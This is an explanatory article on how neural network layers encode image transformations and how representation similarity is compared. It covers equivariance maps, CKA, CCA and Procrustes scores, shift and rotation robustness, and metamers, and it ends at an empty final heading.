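# How neural networks encode image transformations, and how to tell whether two learned representations are equivalent

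## Image representations, transformations and the tools for comparing them

An image representation is a rule that turns a picture into a list of numbers, which a computer can use to classify the picture, find objects in it or compare it with others. Engineers once designed these rules by hand, but neural networks now learn them from examples. A network trained to label photographs computes its answer in stages called layers, and each layer passes a new list of numbers, called features, to the next. Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for, so researchers have to find out by experiment what a layer encodes.

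In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) asked how these features change when someone mirrors, rotates or recolours a photograph, and whether two networks that turn the same photographs into different numbers encode the same information. The longer journal version (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2018) has the same title and extends the experiments to newer networks. Both questions require finding a map, a fixed rule that predicts one list of features from another, and the answers depend on which maps are allowed.

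### What a layer's features are

Let x be an image and φ the function that maps x to the d activations at a chosen layer. The word "representation" refers to both the function φ and the vector φ(x).

In a convolutional network those d numbers form a grid. A filter is a small block of weights. At every position in the image, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, which gives one number per position. A layer has many filters, and each fills its own grid, or channel. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) treats a layer's output as a function that assigns to each position a vector with one entry per channel. The position indicates where something is in the image, and the channels indicate, roughly, what kind of pattern is there. AlexNet, the oldest of the networks that Lenc and Vedaldi examined, has 13 × 13 positions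 with 384 channels each at its third convolutional layer, or 64,896 numbers altogether. With depth, the grid becomes coarser and the number of channels grows. ResNet-50, a deeper and more accurate network, goes from 56 × 56 positions with 256 channels in its early blocks to 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 channels in its last one.

A vision transformer represents an image as a list of vectors instead of using a grid of filters. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide, and multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector of D numbers. The network adds a learned position embedding to every vector, so that later layers can tell where each patch came from, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the list. Each layer takes in these N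 + 1 vectors and outputs the same number of vectors, of the same length. After the last layer, the network predicts the label from the class token. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with nine patches, which become ten vectors. For a 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 patches, the base model, with D = 768, produces 197 vectors, or 151,296 numbers. A researcher may take all of them as φ(x), or only the 768 numbers of the class token, which doesn't correspond to any position in the image.

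A convolutional layer has neighbourhood structure and the handling of shifts built in. In a vision transformer, attention mixes all patches at once, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout before training. The design of a convolutional network therefore largely determines how shifting an image changes the features, whereas in a transformer this mostly has to be measured.

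### Transformations, groups and data augmentation

A transformation g acts on an image x to produce a new image, gx. A geometric transformation, such as a flip, shift, rotation or rescaling, changes where things appear. It satisfies [gx](u) = x(g⁻¹(u)), so the colour at point u of the new image is the colour of the old image at the point that g moves to u. A photometric transformation, such as a change of brightness or hue, sharpening, or lossy compression, leaves things in place and changes the pixel values. Lenc and Vedaldi tested only geometric transformations, although their definitions do not require this restriction.

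Many geometric transformations form groups. Cohen and Welling describe a group as a set of transformations in which applying any two in succession gives another member of the set, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The set therefore also includes the transformation that changes nothing. Shifts by whole pixels form a group on an infinite grid. So do rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a group called C₄, which *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) uses as its standard example of a group acting on images. Adding shifts to these rotations gives a larger group, and adding reflections gives a still larger one, with eight orientations for every shift.

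The group structure of image transformations lets us check claims about how features transform. Four quarter turns return an image to its original orientation, so if a map on the features describes a quarter turn, applying it four times must return the features to their original values.

Real images fit the definition imperfectly. A quarter turn of a square image moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel, so Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) work mainly with C₄ in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*. A 45-degree turn requires interpolation between pixels and pushes the corners out of the frame. Shrinking an image discards pixels and compression discards detail, so neither has a true inverse. We can still study how a single such change affects the features, but we can no longer apply the consistency check.

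Transformations also enter earlier, in training. In data augmentation, developers train a network on altered copies of its images, such as mirrored, cropped or recoloured ones, and keep the labels the same. Schlesinger and colleagues describe this as the alternative to building a symmetry into the architecture, with the drawback that the network tends towards the symmetry but is not guaranteed to obey it. Experimenters have to expect augmentation to affect their results. Lenc and Vedaldi, for example, attribute the small effect of a left-right flip on their networks' deeper features to flips in the training data or its augmentation, so the result is as much about the training recipe as about convolutional networks.

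### The two questions as equations

A representation φ is equivariant with a transformation g if there is a map M_g such that

φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x) for every image x.

The left side computes the features of the transformed image. The right side computes the features of the original image and then applies M_g, which uses no other information about the image. Invariance is the special case in which M_g is the identity, so transforming the image leaves its features unchanged.

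Shifts in a convolutional network are the textbook case. The network applies the same filter weights at every position, so moving the image three pixels to the right also moves each filter's responses three pixels to the right, except at the edges and where the network skips positions to save computation. M_g is then simply a shift of the grid. Mirroring gives a second exact case in HOG, a representation from before deep learning that divides the image into small cells and records, for each cell, a histogram of the directions in which brightness changes. Here M_g only reorders the features. Cells on the left trade places with cells on the right, and within each cell the entry for each direction trades places with the entry for its mirror image.

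For two representations φ and φ′ the corresponding equation is

φ′(x) ≈ E φ(x) for every image x.

If such a map E exists, φ covers φ′, meaning that one can compute everything in φ′ from φ. In 2014, Lenc and Vedaldi called two representations equivalent if a map existed from one to the other. The journal version of their work requires maps in both directions. This usage is better because a rich representation can cover a poor one without the poor one covering it.

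As they stand, both equations are weak constraints. If φ is invertible, the image can in principle be recovered from its features. M_g then exists for any transformation g, because one can recover the image, transform it and compute the features again, which gives M_g = φ ∘ g ∘ φ⁻¹. Similarly, E = φ′ ∘ φ⁻¹ always exists, because one can recover the image and run the other network on it. Raw pixels, taken as a representation, would therefore cover every trained network, and so would encrypted pixels, from which no ordinary classifier could learn anything.

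Invertibility is a plausible assumption. Lenc and Vedaldi cite work that reconstructed images approximately from HOG, and a layer with tens of thousands of real-valued features will almost never give two different photographs exactly the same vector. On a finite set of test images, a look-up table could therefore serve as M_g or E. The existence of M_g constrains φ only when φ maps different images to the same features. If x and x′ have the same features, then gx and gx′ must too, because M_g receives the same input in both cases. Cohen and Welling note this consequence for equivariant networks, and a representation can violate it.

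Lenc and Vedaldi therefore ask what form the map takes, not just whether it exists. They want it to be simple, for instance linear, because the next step after φ is usually a linear classifier or another bank of linear filters, which cannot use information that only a complicated computation could extract. They also require the same map to work for all images, so that it describes the representation rather than a particular image. In practice, this means judging the map on images that were not used to fit it, because a linear map can have enough coefficients to fit targets unrelated to φ. For the AlexNet layer above, the full map has about 4.2 billion coefficients. Predicting a single feature uses 64,896 of them, enough to fit almost any target perfectly on a smaller number of images.

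### From strict maps to loose ones

"Simple" is a matter of degree. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines equivalence only relative to a stated group of maps. Two representations are equivalent if some map in the group takes one to the other. The group property matters in feature space too, because inverses make equivalence hold in both directions, and composition means that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. For representations with the same number of features, the usual families of maps nest inside one another.

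| Family of maps | What a map may do to the features | What it always preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | nothing | everything |
| Permutation | put them in a new order | each single feature, under a new number |
| Orthogonal | rotate or mirror feature space | distances and angles between images |
| Invertible linear | also stretch and shear feature space | whatever a linear readout can extract |
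| Any one-to-one map | rearrange the vectors arbitrarily | which images have different features |

Rotating feature space replaces each feature with a weighted mixture of the original features, while keeping the distance between any two images in that space the same. It is unrelated to rotating a picture. Representations can also differ by a uniform scaling or an added constant vector, but these differences are minor, and most methods remove them beforehand by centring and rescaling the data.

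The right family depends on what one considers arbitrary. The numbering of features surely is arbitrary, because a network computes the same output if one reorders the features of a layer and the weights that receive them. Klabunde and colleagues give a case where even rotation changes too much, using word representations whose axes run between named opposites such as bright and dark. A rotation would keep every distance, but the axes would lose their meaning.

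Researchers disagree about a looser standard of equivalence, which treats two representations as the same if an invertible linear transformation turns one into the other. Suppose the next layer multiplies the features X by weights W. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the output unchanged. Raghu and others concluded in 2017 that a comparison of representations should ignore every such A. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues reply in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that A does affect training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns faster along directions in which the features vary a lot, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar directions of large variation. A comparison that ignores A loses this information because it treats directions of large and small variation alike.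 Their argument is persuasive if the aim is to describe what training produced. The older position still has force for judging what a later layer could extract with suitable weights, except where the variation along a direction is too small to distinguish from noise.

Even invertible linear maps cannot relate networks of different widths, because a linear map from 384 channels to 256, for example, has no inverse. One then has to fit and test a separate map in each direction.

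### Three scores

One way to compare two sets of features is to fit a map between them and check its predictions. The other is to compute a score that does not change under a chosen family of maps. For n images, table X holds the features from the first representation, with one row per image and one column per feature, and table Y holds those from the second. The mean of each column is then subtracted from that column. Three scores are common in the literature, and recent work such as *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) still defines all three as points of reference.

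Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the images. It then looks for the next best pair among sums uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the narrower table, with p columns, has no more to offer. The usual score is the average of these correlations:

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p, where ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ).

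An invertible linear map changes the weights wᵢ that achieve the maximum but not the maximum itself, so CCA equals 1 whenever such a map relates X to Y.

The Procrustes distance allows only rotations and mirrorings. Find the orthogonal matrix Q that brings X as close as possible to Y, and measure what is left:

d²(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖² over all Q with QᵀQ = I.

The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In this form both tables need the same number of columns. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) first divide each table by its norm, so d² lies between 0 and 2. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) turns the distance into a similarity that equals 1 for a perfect fit.

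Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) does without any alignment:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products of every feature in X with every feature in Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that it can also be computed from the similarities between images. The dot products of every pair of images in X form an n × n table of similarities, and those in Y form another. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives the same number. CKA is thus the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating the feature space doesn't change the dot products between images, so it doesn't change the score.

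### CKA by hand

Suppose a layer with two features gives image A the values (3, 4), image B (1, 4) and image C (2, 1). The column means are 2 and 3, so the centred rows are A (1, 1), B (−1, 1) and C (0, −2).

Now alter the representation in two ways. A quarter turn of feature space sends (a, b) to (−b, a), which gives A (−1, 1), B (−1, −1) and C (2, 0). Tripling the first feature gives A (3, 1), B (−3, 1) and C (0, −2). The dot products are:

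| Pair of images | Original | Rotated | First feature tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B with B | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| C with C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A with B | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| A with C | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B with C | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Each pair of different images counts twice because the full table includes both A with B and B with A. The sum of squares for the original is 4 + 4 + 16 + 2 × (0 + 4 + 4) = 40. The rotated version has the same entries, so CKA = 40/(√40 × √40) = 1.

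For the stretched version, the products with the original sum to 20 + 20 + 16 + 2 × (0 + 4 + 4) = 72, and its own squares sum to 100 + 100 + 16 + 2 × (64 + 4 + 4) = 360. Hence CKA = 72/(√40 × √360) = 72/120 = 0.6. Stretching lowers the score from 1 to 0.6 even though it loses no information, since dividing the first feature by three restores the original exactly.

Tripling the second feature instead gives 0.96. That feature already varied more than the first (its squared values sum to 6, against 2), so making it more dominant hardly changes the pattern of similarities. CKA depends mostly on the directions of largest variation, which Ding and colleagues consider a weakness.

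The Procrustes distance behaves similarly here: it is 0 after the rotation, and with both tables scaled to norm 1, the squared distance is about 0.27 after the first feature is tripled. CCA equals 1 in both cases, as it should for invertible linear maps. But in this example it would also equal 1 for any unrelated layer whose two features were not multiples of each other. Three centred values have only two degrees of freedom, so a weighted sum of two independent features can reproduce any feature of the other layer. Kornblith and colleagues prove the general result that once a layer has at least as many features as there are images, no score that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps can distinguish between full-rank representations. For the 64,896 features of the AlexNet layer, a test set of 50,000 images would be too small. SVCCA, a variant proposed by Raghu and others, first reduces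 each table to the directions that account for most of its variance, usually 99 per cent, and then applies CCA to those. This makes the computation workable, but stretching the features can now change the score, which Raghu and others had chosen CCA to avoid.

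## Invariance and how it is tested

Exact invariance requires φ(gx) = φ(x) for every image x. A function that gives every image the same features satisfies this condition but is useless, as Lenc and Vedaldi point out. An invariance score therefore means little unless we also know how well the representation separates different images.

Another problem is that invariance to a transformation implies invariance to repeating it. Suppose that shrinking an image to 90 per cent of its size never changes its features. Shrinking the result again doesn't change them either, so φ(gⁿx) = φ(x) for any number n of repetitions. After 52 repetitions, a photograph 224 pixels wide is less than one pixel wide. Any two photographs that shrink to a pixel of the same colour would therefore have identical features, whatever they show. Rotation can also make one object look like another. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural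 Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) left the digit 9 out of its experiments with rotated handwritten digits because it looks like an upside-down 6.

In practice, researchers use a relaxed condition, which Lenc and Vedaldi write as

‖φ(gx) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε‖g‖.

Here ‖g‖ is the size of the transformation, in pixels or degrees for instance, and ε is the furthest the features may move per unit of size. Under this condition, repeating the transformation n times may move the features by up to nε‖g‖. A slight rescaling must therefore change the features only slightly, but shrinking the image to a single pixel may change them completely.

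### Distances need a baseline

A value of ε can't be interpreted on its own, because features have no natural unit. As Kvinge and colleagues point out, multiplying a layer's features by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged but makes every distance between features ten times as large.

The problem also arises in measurements of real models. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports how far the embeddings of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model that takes in images and text, move when the image shifts. Two kinds of embedding move by similar average distances, 59.3 and 55.9, but the second changes direction nearly twice as much. The cosine similarity between the embeddings before and after the shift is 0.981 for the first kind (an angle of about 11 degrees) and 0.932 for the second (about 21 degrees). The distances are similar only because the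 second kind's vectors are roughly half as long.

Kvinge and colleagues therefore divide by the typical distance between different images:

score = (1/M) × average of ‖φ(gx) − φ̄(x)‖ over all images x and transformations g.

Here φ̄(x) is the mean of the features over all transformed copies of x, and M is the average distance between the features of different images. A score of zero means exact invariance. A higher score means that transforming an image changes its features more, relative to the average distance between different images. For a constant function, both distances are zero and the score is undefined, so the function no longer counts as perfectly invariant.

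*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a thesis on how networks learn invariances, uses generic changes as the baseline instead of unrelated images. It compares a network's sensitivity to these changes with its sensitivity to changes that preserve the label. This helps distinguish a network that ignores a particular transformation from one that responds weakly to everything.

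The choice of distance can reverse a ranking. Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks that have 45-degree rotations built into their architecture. Both kinds classified over 98 per cent of randomly rotated digits correctly. The networks with built-in rotations had more invariant features when measured by normalised Euclidean distance, but less invariant features when measured by normalised cosine similarity. Without the division by M, their features were more invariant by cosine similarity too, so Kvinge and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that ordinary networks place different digits further apart while gathering the copies of each digit less tightly. Whether that counts as more invariance depends on what the features are for. The wider spacing helps a nearest-neighbour search, but not a user who needs the same vector for every orientation.

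### Single units

An older test, which Goodfellow and others proposed in 2009, measures the invariance of one unit of a network at a time. The experimenter sets a threshold above which the unit counts as firing. The global firing rate G is the share of all images on which the unit fires. To find the local firing rate L, the experimenter transforms images that make the unit fire and measures the share of the transformed copies on which it still fires. The unit's invariance score is L/G.

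If a unit fires on 1 per cent of all images but on 60 per cent of the rotated copies of images that activate it, its score is 60. A unit that fires on everything has L = G = 1 and scores only 1, so the ratio handles the constant function the same way division by M does. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) replaces firing rates with the variance of an activation, so the same kind of measurement can be made for a unit, a layer or a whole network.

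Such scores are limited because they treat each unit as meaningful by itself. The 2023 thesis criticises Goodfellow's method for assuming that neurons specialise in particular invariances, and *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) adds that networks spread geometric information over many units jointly. Suppose a layer has two features, a and b, and only b changes when the image rotates. If we replace them with a + b and a − b, both new features change with rotation, so a test of single units finds no invariance, even though half the sum of the new features is exactly a.

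### Stable predictions under small shifts

The most common test is to shift the image and check whether the network still gives the same label, without examining its features. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, distinguish two measures. Consistency is the probability that a randomly chosen shift leaves the output unchanged. Adversarial robustness is the share of images for which no allowed shift changes the output, so it cannot exceed consistency.

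Azulay and Weiss (2018) drew attention to the problem in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, reporting that one fixed, imperceptible change could fool the networks of the time in 30 per cent of cases. Some of their tests placed a shrunken image inside a larger frame, a format absent from the networks' training data, so the figure may not apply to ordinary photographs. They also distinguished full invariance, where a system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, from partial invariance, where it does so only for patterns like those in its training set. Data augmentation can produce partial invariance without full invariance. Zhang and others later attributed much of the instability to aliasing, an error that arises when a layer skips positions.

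More recent networks are steadier, though far from perfect. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested XCiT, a vision transformer whose attention mixes channels instead of patches. They applied cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the frame re-enter on the other, to photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories.

| Version of XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Same label after whole-pixel shift | Same label after half-pixel shift | Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift |
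|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% |

In the worst case, where an adversary chooses a shift of up to six pixels in each direction, the standard network loses 11 points of accuracy. Adaptive sampling, which chooses the grid of retained positions based on the image, gives perfect stability for whole-pixel shifts, but half-pixel shifts still change 6 per cent of the predicted labels. The alias-free version handles both kinds of shift but takes 487 hours to train instead of 69.

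An invariance claim must specify the transformation precisely. Shifman and Weiss argue that cyclic shifts are the wrong transformation for most purposes, because a camera that turns slightly loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains a new strip on the other. They simulate this by moving a crop within a larger picture. In similar tests by Michaeli and Soudry, a plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than any other network tested when the crop moved by whole pixels, but it did better than several hybrid designs when the image moved by fractions of a pixel.

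### Stable labels with unstable features

A label is a coarse summary of the features. To test the features themselves, Shifman and Weiss used them to find the picture most similar to a given image among 1,300 images of the same class, then checked whether shifting the given image by one pixel changed the result. They tested DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels; OpenCLIP, which learned from images and their captions; and an alias-free convolutional network built to withstand cyclic shifts.

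| Network | Same label, random shift | Same neighbour, random shift | Same label, worst shift | Same neighbour, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 76.0% | 86.5% | 46.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 82.0% | 85.4% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 84.8% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| Alias-free network | 99.1% | 96.5% | 97.3% | 89.8% |

Shifting an image by one pixel almost never changes the label DINOv2 assigns, but for more than a third of the images, at least one such shift changes the nearest neighbour. A random nine-pixel shift leaves the label unchanged in 95.9 per cent of cases and the nearest neighbour unchanged in 74.8 per cent.

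In the nearest-neighbour test, a new neighbour doesn't prove that the features moved far, because a tiny movement can swap two pictures that are almost equally close to the original. But near-ties cannot fully explain the changes of neighbour, because the alias-free network keeps its neighbour much more often in the same test, even though it classifies fewer images correctly than DINOv2 (75 against 84 per cent).

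Kvinge and colleagues prove with a small example that an invariant output does not require invariant features. The "image" is two numbers, and the transformation swaps them. The first layer doubles the first number, and the second layer turns its two inputs a and b into (a + 2b)/4. The image (1, 3) has the features (2, 3) and the output 2. The swapped image (3, 1) has the features (6, 1) and the same output. The first layer's features depend on the order of the numbers, which the second layer discards. Similarly, a classifier's label stays the same when shifting an image changes its features but keeps them within the region for that label.

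Invariant features do imply invariant outputs, since later layers that receive identical features must produce identical outputs. But the invariance has to be exact, because a later layer can amplify even a slight difference in the features and change the label.

Untrained networks give a more extreme case. Kvinge and colleagues measured invariance to rotation both in the last features before the classifier and in the output probabilities. Networks with random weights had far less invariant features than trained ones, but their output probabilities were the most stable of all, so a test of output stability alone would have ranked them first. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that this is probably because an untrained network's output hardly depends on the image.

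*Same Answer, Different Representations* finds a related effect in current vision-language models. Overlaying text on an image changes the spatial structure of the model's internal representation even when its answer stays the same.

Choosing the input crop consistently can also stabilise the result without making the network more invariant. Shifman and Weiss score every crop of an image with a fixed rule and pass only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a one-pixel shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. Even a rule based on a random filter works, because the choice only has to be repeatable. With DINOv2, this method raised the share of images that keep their neighbour under the worst one-pixel shift from 62.4 to about 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

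### Rotation in current models

Rotation has a stronger effect. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated printed letters and handwritten characters from 50 scripts and compared their features before and after. They tested four image encoders, including DINOv2, SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. For all four, cosine similarity stayed high up to about 30 degrees and then fell, most for DINOv2 and less for SigLIP and the Qwen encoder. The smaller drops could mean that these two encoders tolerate rotation better, but raw cosine similarity would also stay high if an encoder gave all characters similar features.

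Qiu and colleagues also showed complete vision-language models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. They tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. For photographs turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, GPT-5.2 recognised 99.0 per cent of the true pairs and Gemini 85.3 per cent. The figures were 84.8 and 73.2 per cent for sketches turned by the same angles, and 53.4 and 78.6 per cent for printed letters turned by 10 to 90 degrees.

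Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on recognising familiar content and lack a general grasp of geometry. The gap between photographs and sketches supports this, but it is less direct evidence about the features. If an encoder gave a letter and its rotated copy identical features, matching them would be trivial, so the missed pairs suggest that the features are not fully invariant. The model may also miss pairs because the part that produces the answer fails to use a similarity that the features contain.

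Deeper layers of a network tend to be more tolerant of geometric changes. Lin and colleagues applied small rotations, shifts and rescalings to the inputs of a ResNet-18 and used a score that approaches 1 when the spatial pattern of the features stays the same. The score rose from 0.11 in early layers to 0.34 in the deepest. In a separate comparison, training on images altered in the same ways raised the deepest layer's score from 0.28 to 0.41. The training objective also matters. Kvinge and colleagues tested four ResNets with left-right flips and found that the most invariant was SimCLR, which is explicitly trained to produce similar features for an image and its mirrored copy.

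### Searching for images with the same features

All these tests begin with a transformation that the experimenter has chosen, so they cannot reveal an invariance that nobody thought to look for. The reverse test begins with the features of an image x and searches for a different image x′ to which the layer gives almost the same features. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, define such identically represented inputs, a notion they take from Nanda and others (2022), by the condition

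‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖ ≤ ρ,

where ρ is a small tolerance. An exact match, with ρ = 0, is hard to reach in practice.

The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but changes the pixels instead of the weights. It starts from an image of uniform random noise, computes the layer's features and measures their distance from φ(x). It then adjusts every pixel to reduce that distance, and repeats these steps until the match is close enough. This is possible even though, as argued earlier, a large layer almost never gives two photographs the same vector, because x′ need not resemble a photograph and the match need not be exact.

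Dividing the distance between two feature vectors by the length of φ(x) removes the arbitrary scale of the features. But if the feature vectors of all images share a large common component, even those of unrelated photographs may differ by only a small fraction of that length. Two feature vectors therefore match convincingly only if they are much closer together than those of unrelated photographs.

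For deep layers of ordinary networks, an image found by a search that starts from noise often still looks like noise to a person, even though the layer represents it almost exactly as it represents the target image, such as a photograph of a dog. This proves that some images with the photograph's features at that layer look like noise, but not that most do, because such a search tends to find a solution near its starting point.

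Nanda and others used such images to compare two networks. They generated matches for the first network and measured how similar the second network's features were for each original and its match. If the similarity is high, the second network shares the first one's invariances. The result can differ when the networks swap roles, because one may ignore everything the other ignores and more. Ordinary similarity scores, which use only the original photographs, miss such differences. Athanasiadis and colleagues used the same kind of images to train the map that joins two networks in a stitching experiment.

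Feather and others (2023) used human observers instead of a second network. They called the generated stimuli model metamers, after the term for physically different colours that look the same to a person, and asked people to identify what the stimuli showed. People often could not recognise metamers generated from late stages of a network. This happened for both vision and hearing networks, and for networks trained with and without labels. Some targeted changes to the networks made the metamers easier to recognise but did not close the gap between networks and people.

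Feather and others found that metamers from these late layers that people could not recognise tended to be misclassified by other networks too. If the late layers discarded only information that any good classifier can do without, other networks trained for the same task should have recognised these metamers. Much of what a late layer discards is therefore specific to that network and goes beyond what the task requires.

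## Equivariance tested by fitting a map between features

Features that change when someone transforms an image may still change predictably. Lenc and Vedaldi test for this by regression. They choose one transformation g, such as a vertical flip, and compute the features of many images before and after it. Then they look for the matrix A and the vector b that best predict the features after the transformation from the features before it:

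minimise λR(A) + (1/n) × the sum of ℓ(φ(gxᵢ), Aφ(xᵢ) + b) over n training images.

The loss ℓ measures how far each prediction is from the true features. The regulariser R penalises matrices that are unlikely to work on new images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fitted pair (A, b) defines the equivariance map M_g. Its error on images outside the training set measures how far the representation is from being equivariant with an affine M_g.

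### A flip that only reorders features

A left-right flip only reorders HOG features, so the exact map is known. For example, if an image has two cells side by side, each with four gradient directions, the flip swaps the cells and also swaps the 45° and 135° entries within each cell.

| Cell | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, original image | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, original image | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
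| Left, flipped image | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Right, flipped image | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Here M_g is an 8 × 8 matrix with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. Applying it twice restores the original numbers, just as flipping twice restores the image.

A half turn of the image also permutes the HOG features exactly, but a quarter turn does not. Most versions of HOG sort gradient directions into nine bins, each 20 degrees wide, so a quarter turn moves every gradient by four and a half bins.

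### Why a full matrix overfits

Lenc and Vedaldi first fitted maps for small HOG arrays, predicting a block of 5 × 5 cells from the surrounding 9 × 9 so that rotated content stayed inside the frame. Even at this size, A has about a million coefficients. Each output feature has roughly 2,500 possible inputs, but there were only 1,000 training images, so ordinary least squares overfitted, matching those images but doing badly on 1,000 new ones.

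Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, did better. But this penalty tends to produce many small coefficients, whereas the flip above needs one large coefficient per row. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore allowed each row only k non-zero entries, chosen by forward selection, which repeatedly adds the input feature that most reduces the remaining error. Five coefficients per output, or 0.2 per cent of the matrix, worked best. For a half turn, forward selection had zero error, while least squares and ridge regression failed to find the exact permutation from the same data.

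Lenc and Vedaldi also use geometry to constrain the map. The content at position (u, v) after the transformation came from a known place in the original image, so they allow only the m × m cells nearest that place as inputs. With this constraint, all three methods performed about equally well on a 45-degree rotation for m up to 3, and five coefficients from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood gave the lowest error. The constraint also cut the fitting time for a 9 × 9 array from 281 to 13 seconds.

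A poor fit is therefore weak evidence against equivariance. HOG is exactly equivariant to half turns, and two standard regression methods missed it.

To check whether the predicted features were usable, Lenc and Vedaldi trained a linear classifier on HOG features to distinguish cat faces from dog faces. Its accuracy fell sharply when they rotated the test images. When they corrected the features with the fitted maps, the classifier did nearly as well at every angle and scale as on the original images.

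### The transformation layer

Lenc and Vedaldi avoid the 4.2 billion coefficients of a full matrix for AlexNet's third convolutional layer by assuming that M_g treats every position alike, as a flip, rotation or rescaling does with the image itself. They build it as an extra network layer that works in two steps:

1. Move the positions. The layer takes the vector of channels at each grid position and puts it where g moves that position. For a vertical flip, this reverses the order of the rows. If the new position falls between grid points, the layer divides the vector among the nearest four. Lenc and Vedaldi call this step P_g. It has nothing to learn.
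2. Mix the channels. A bank of filters, F_g, computes each new channel from all the old channels in a small m × m neighbourhood. If one channel responds to edges that rise to the right and another to edges that fall to the right, a flip should exchange their responses, and F_g can learn to do this.

With 384 channels and m = 3, the filters have 3 × 3 × 384 × 384 ≈ 1.3 million weights, about 3,000 times fewer than the full matrix.

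The transformation layer can also be trained using image labels. It is inserted between a network's first layers φ and its remaining layers ψ, both of which are frozen. The network is given transformed images, and only the inserted layer's weights are adjusted until the network outputs the right labels. The layer then has to undo the transformation inside the network. Its target is the correct label rather than a particular set of features, so it may learn to exploit the classifier.

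### Results for AlexNet

Lenc and Vedaldi applied this method to AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, convolutional networks from 2012 to 2016, so their results cover an older generation of models. On unaltered ImageNet images, AlexNet's top-ranked label was wrong 43 per cent of the time.

| Where the map acts | Left-right flip | Vertical flip | Shrinking by a factor of √2 | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
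| No map | 44% | 75% | 61% | 75% |
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| Layer 2 | 45% | 46% | 48% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 45% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 44% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 44% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

A vertical flip raises the error by 32 points. A map at layer 1 removes the whole increase, and a map at layer 5 removes 24 points of it. The layer 1 result is less surprising, because rearranging the pixels undoes a flip exactly and layer 1 is only one set of filters away from the pixels. By layer 5, the network has combined and discarded much more, so the success of a small linear map there is better evidence that the learned features have a regular structure. The table doesn't show why the other eight points remain. Layer 5 may have lost information about upside-down images, or kept information that only a more complicated map could use.

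Left-right flips barely affect the network, so there is little for a map to correct. Lenc and Vedaldi write that for rescaling, too, a fitted map is no better than leaving the features unchanged, but in their table the maps lower the error from 61 per cent to between 45 and 50. Their claim makes sense if it refers only to the channels, with the positions already moved.

The early layers of VGG16 and ResNet-50 were also easy to correct. The fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG16, which no longer have a grid of positions, were harder to correct. ResNet-50's deeper layers stayed closer to equivariance than those of the other two networks. Lenc and Vedaldi attribute this to ResNet-50 keeping a spatial grid for longer.

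### Finding the invariant channels

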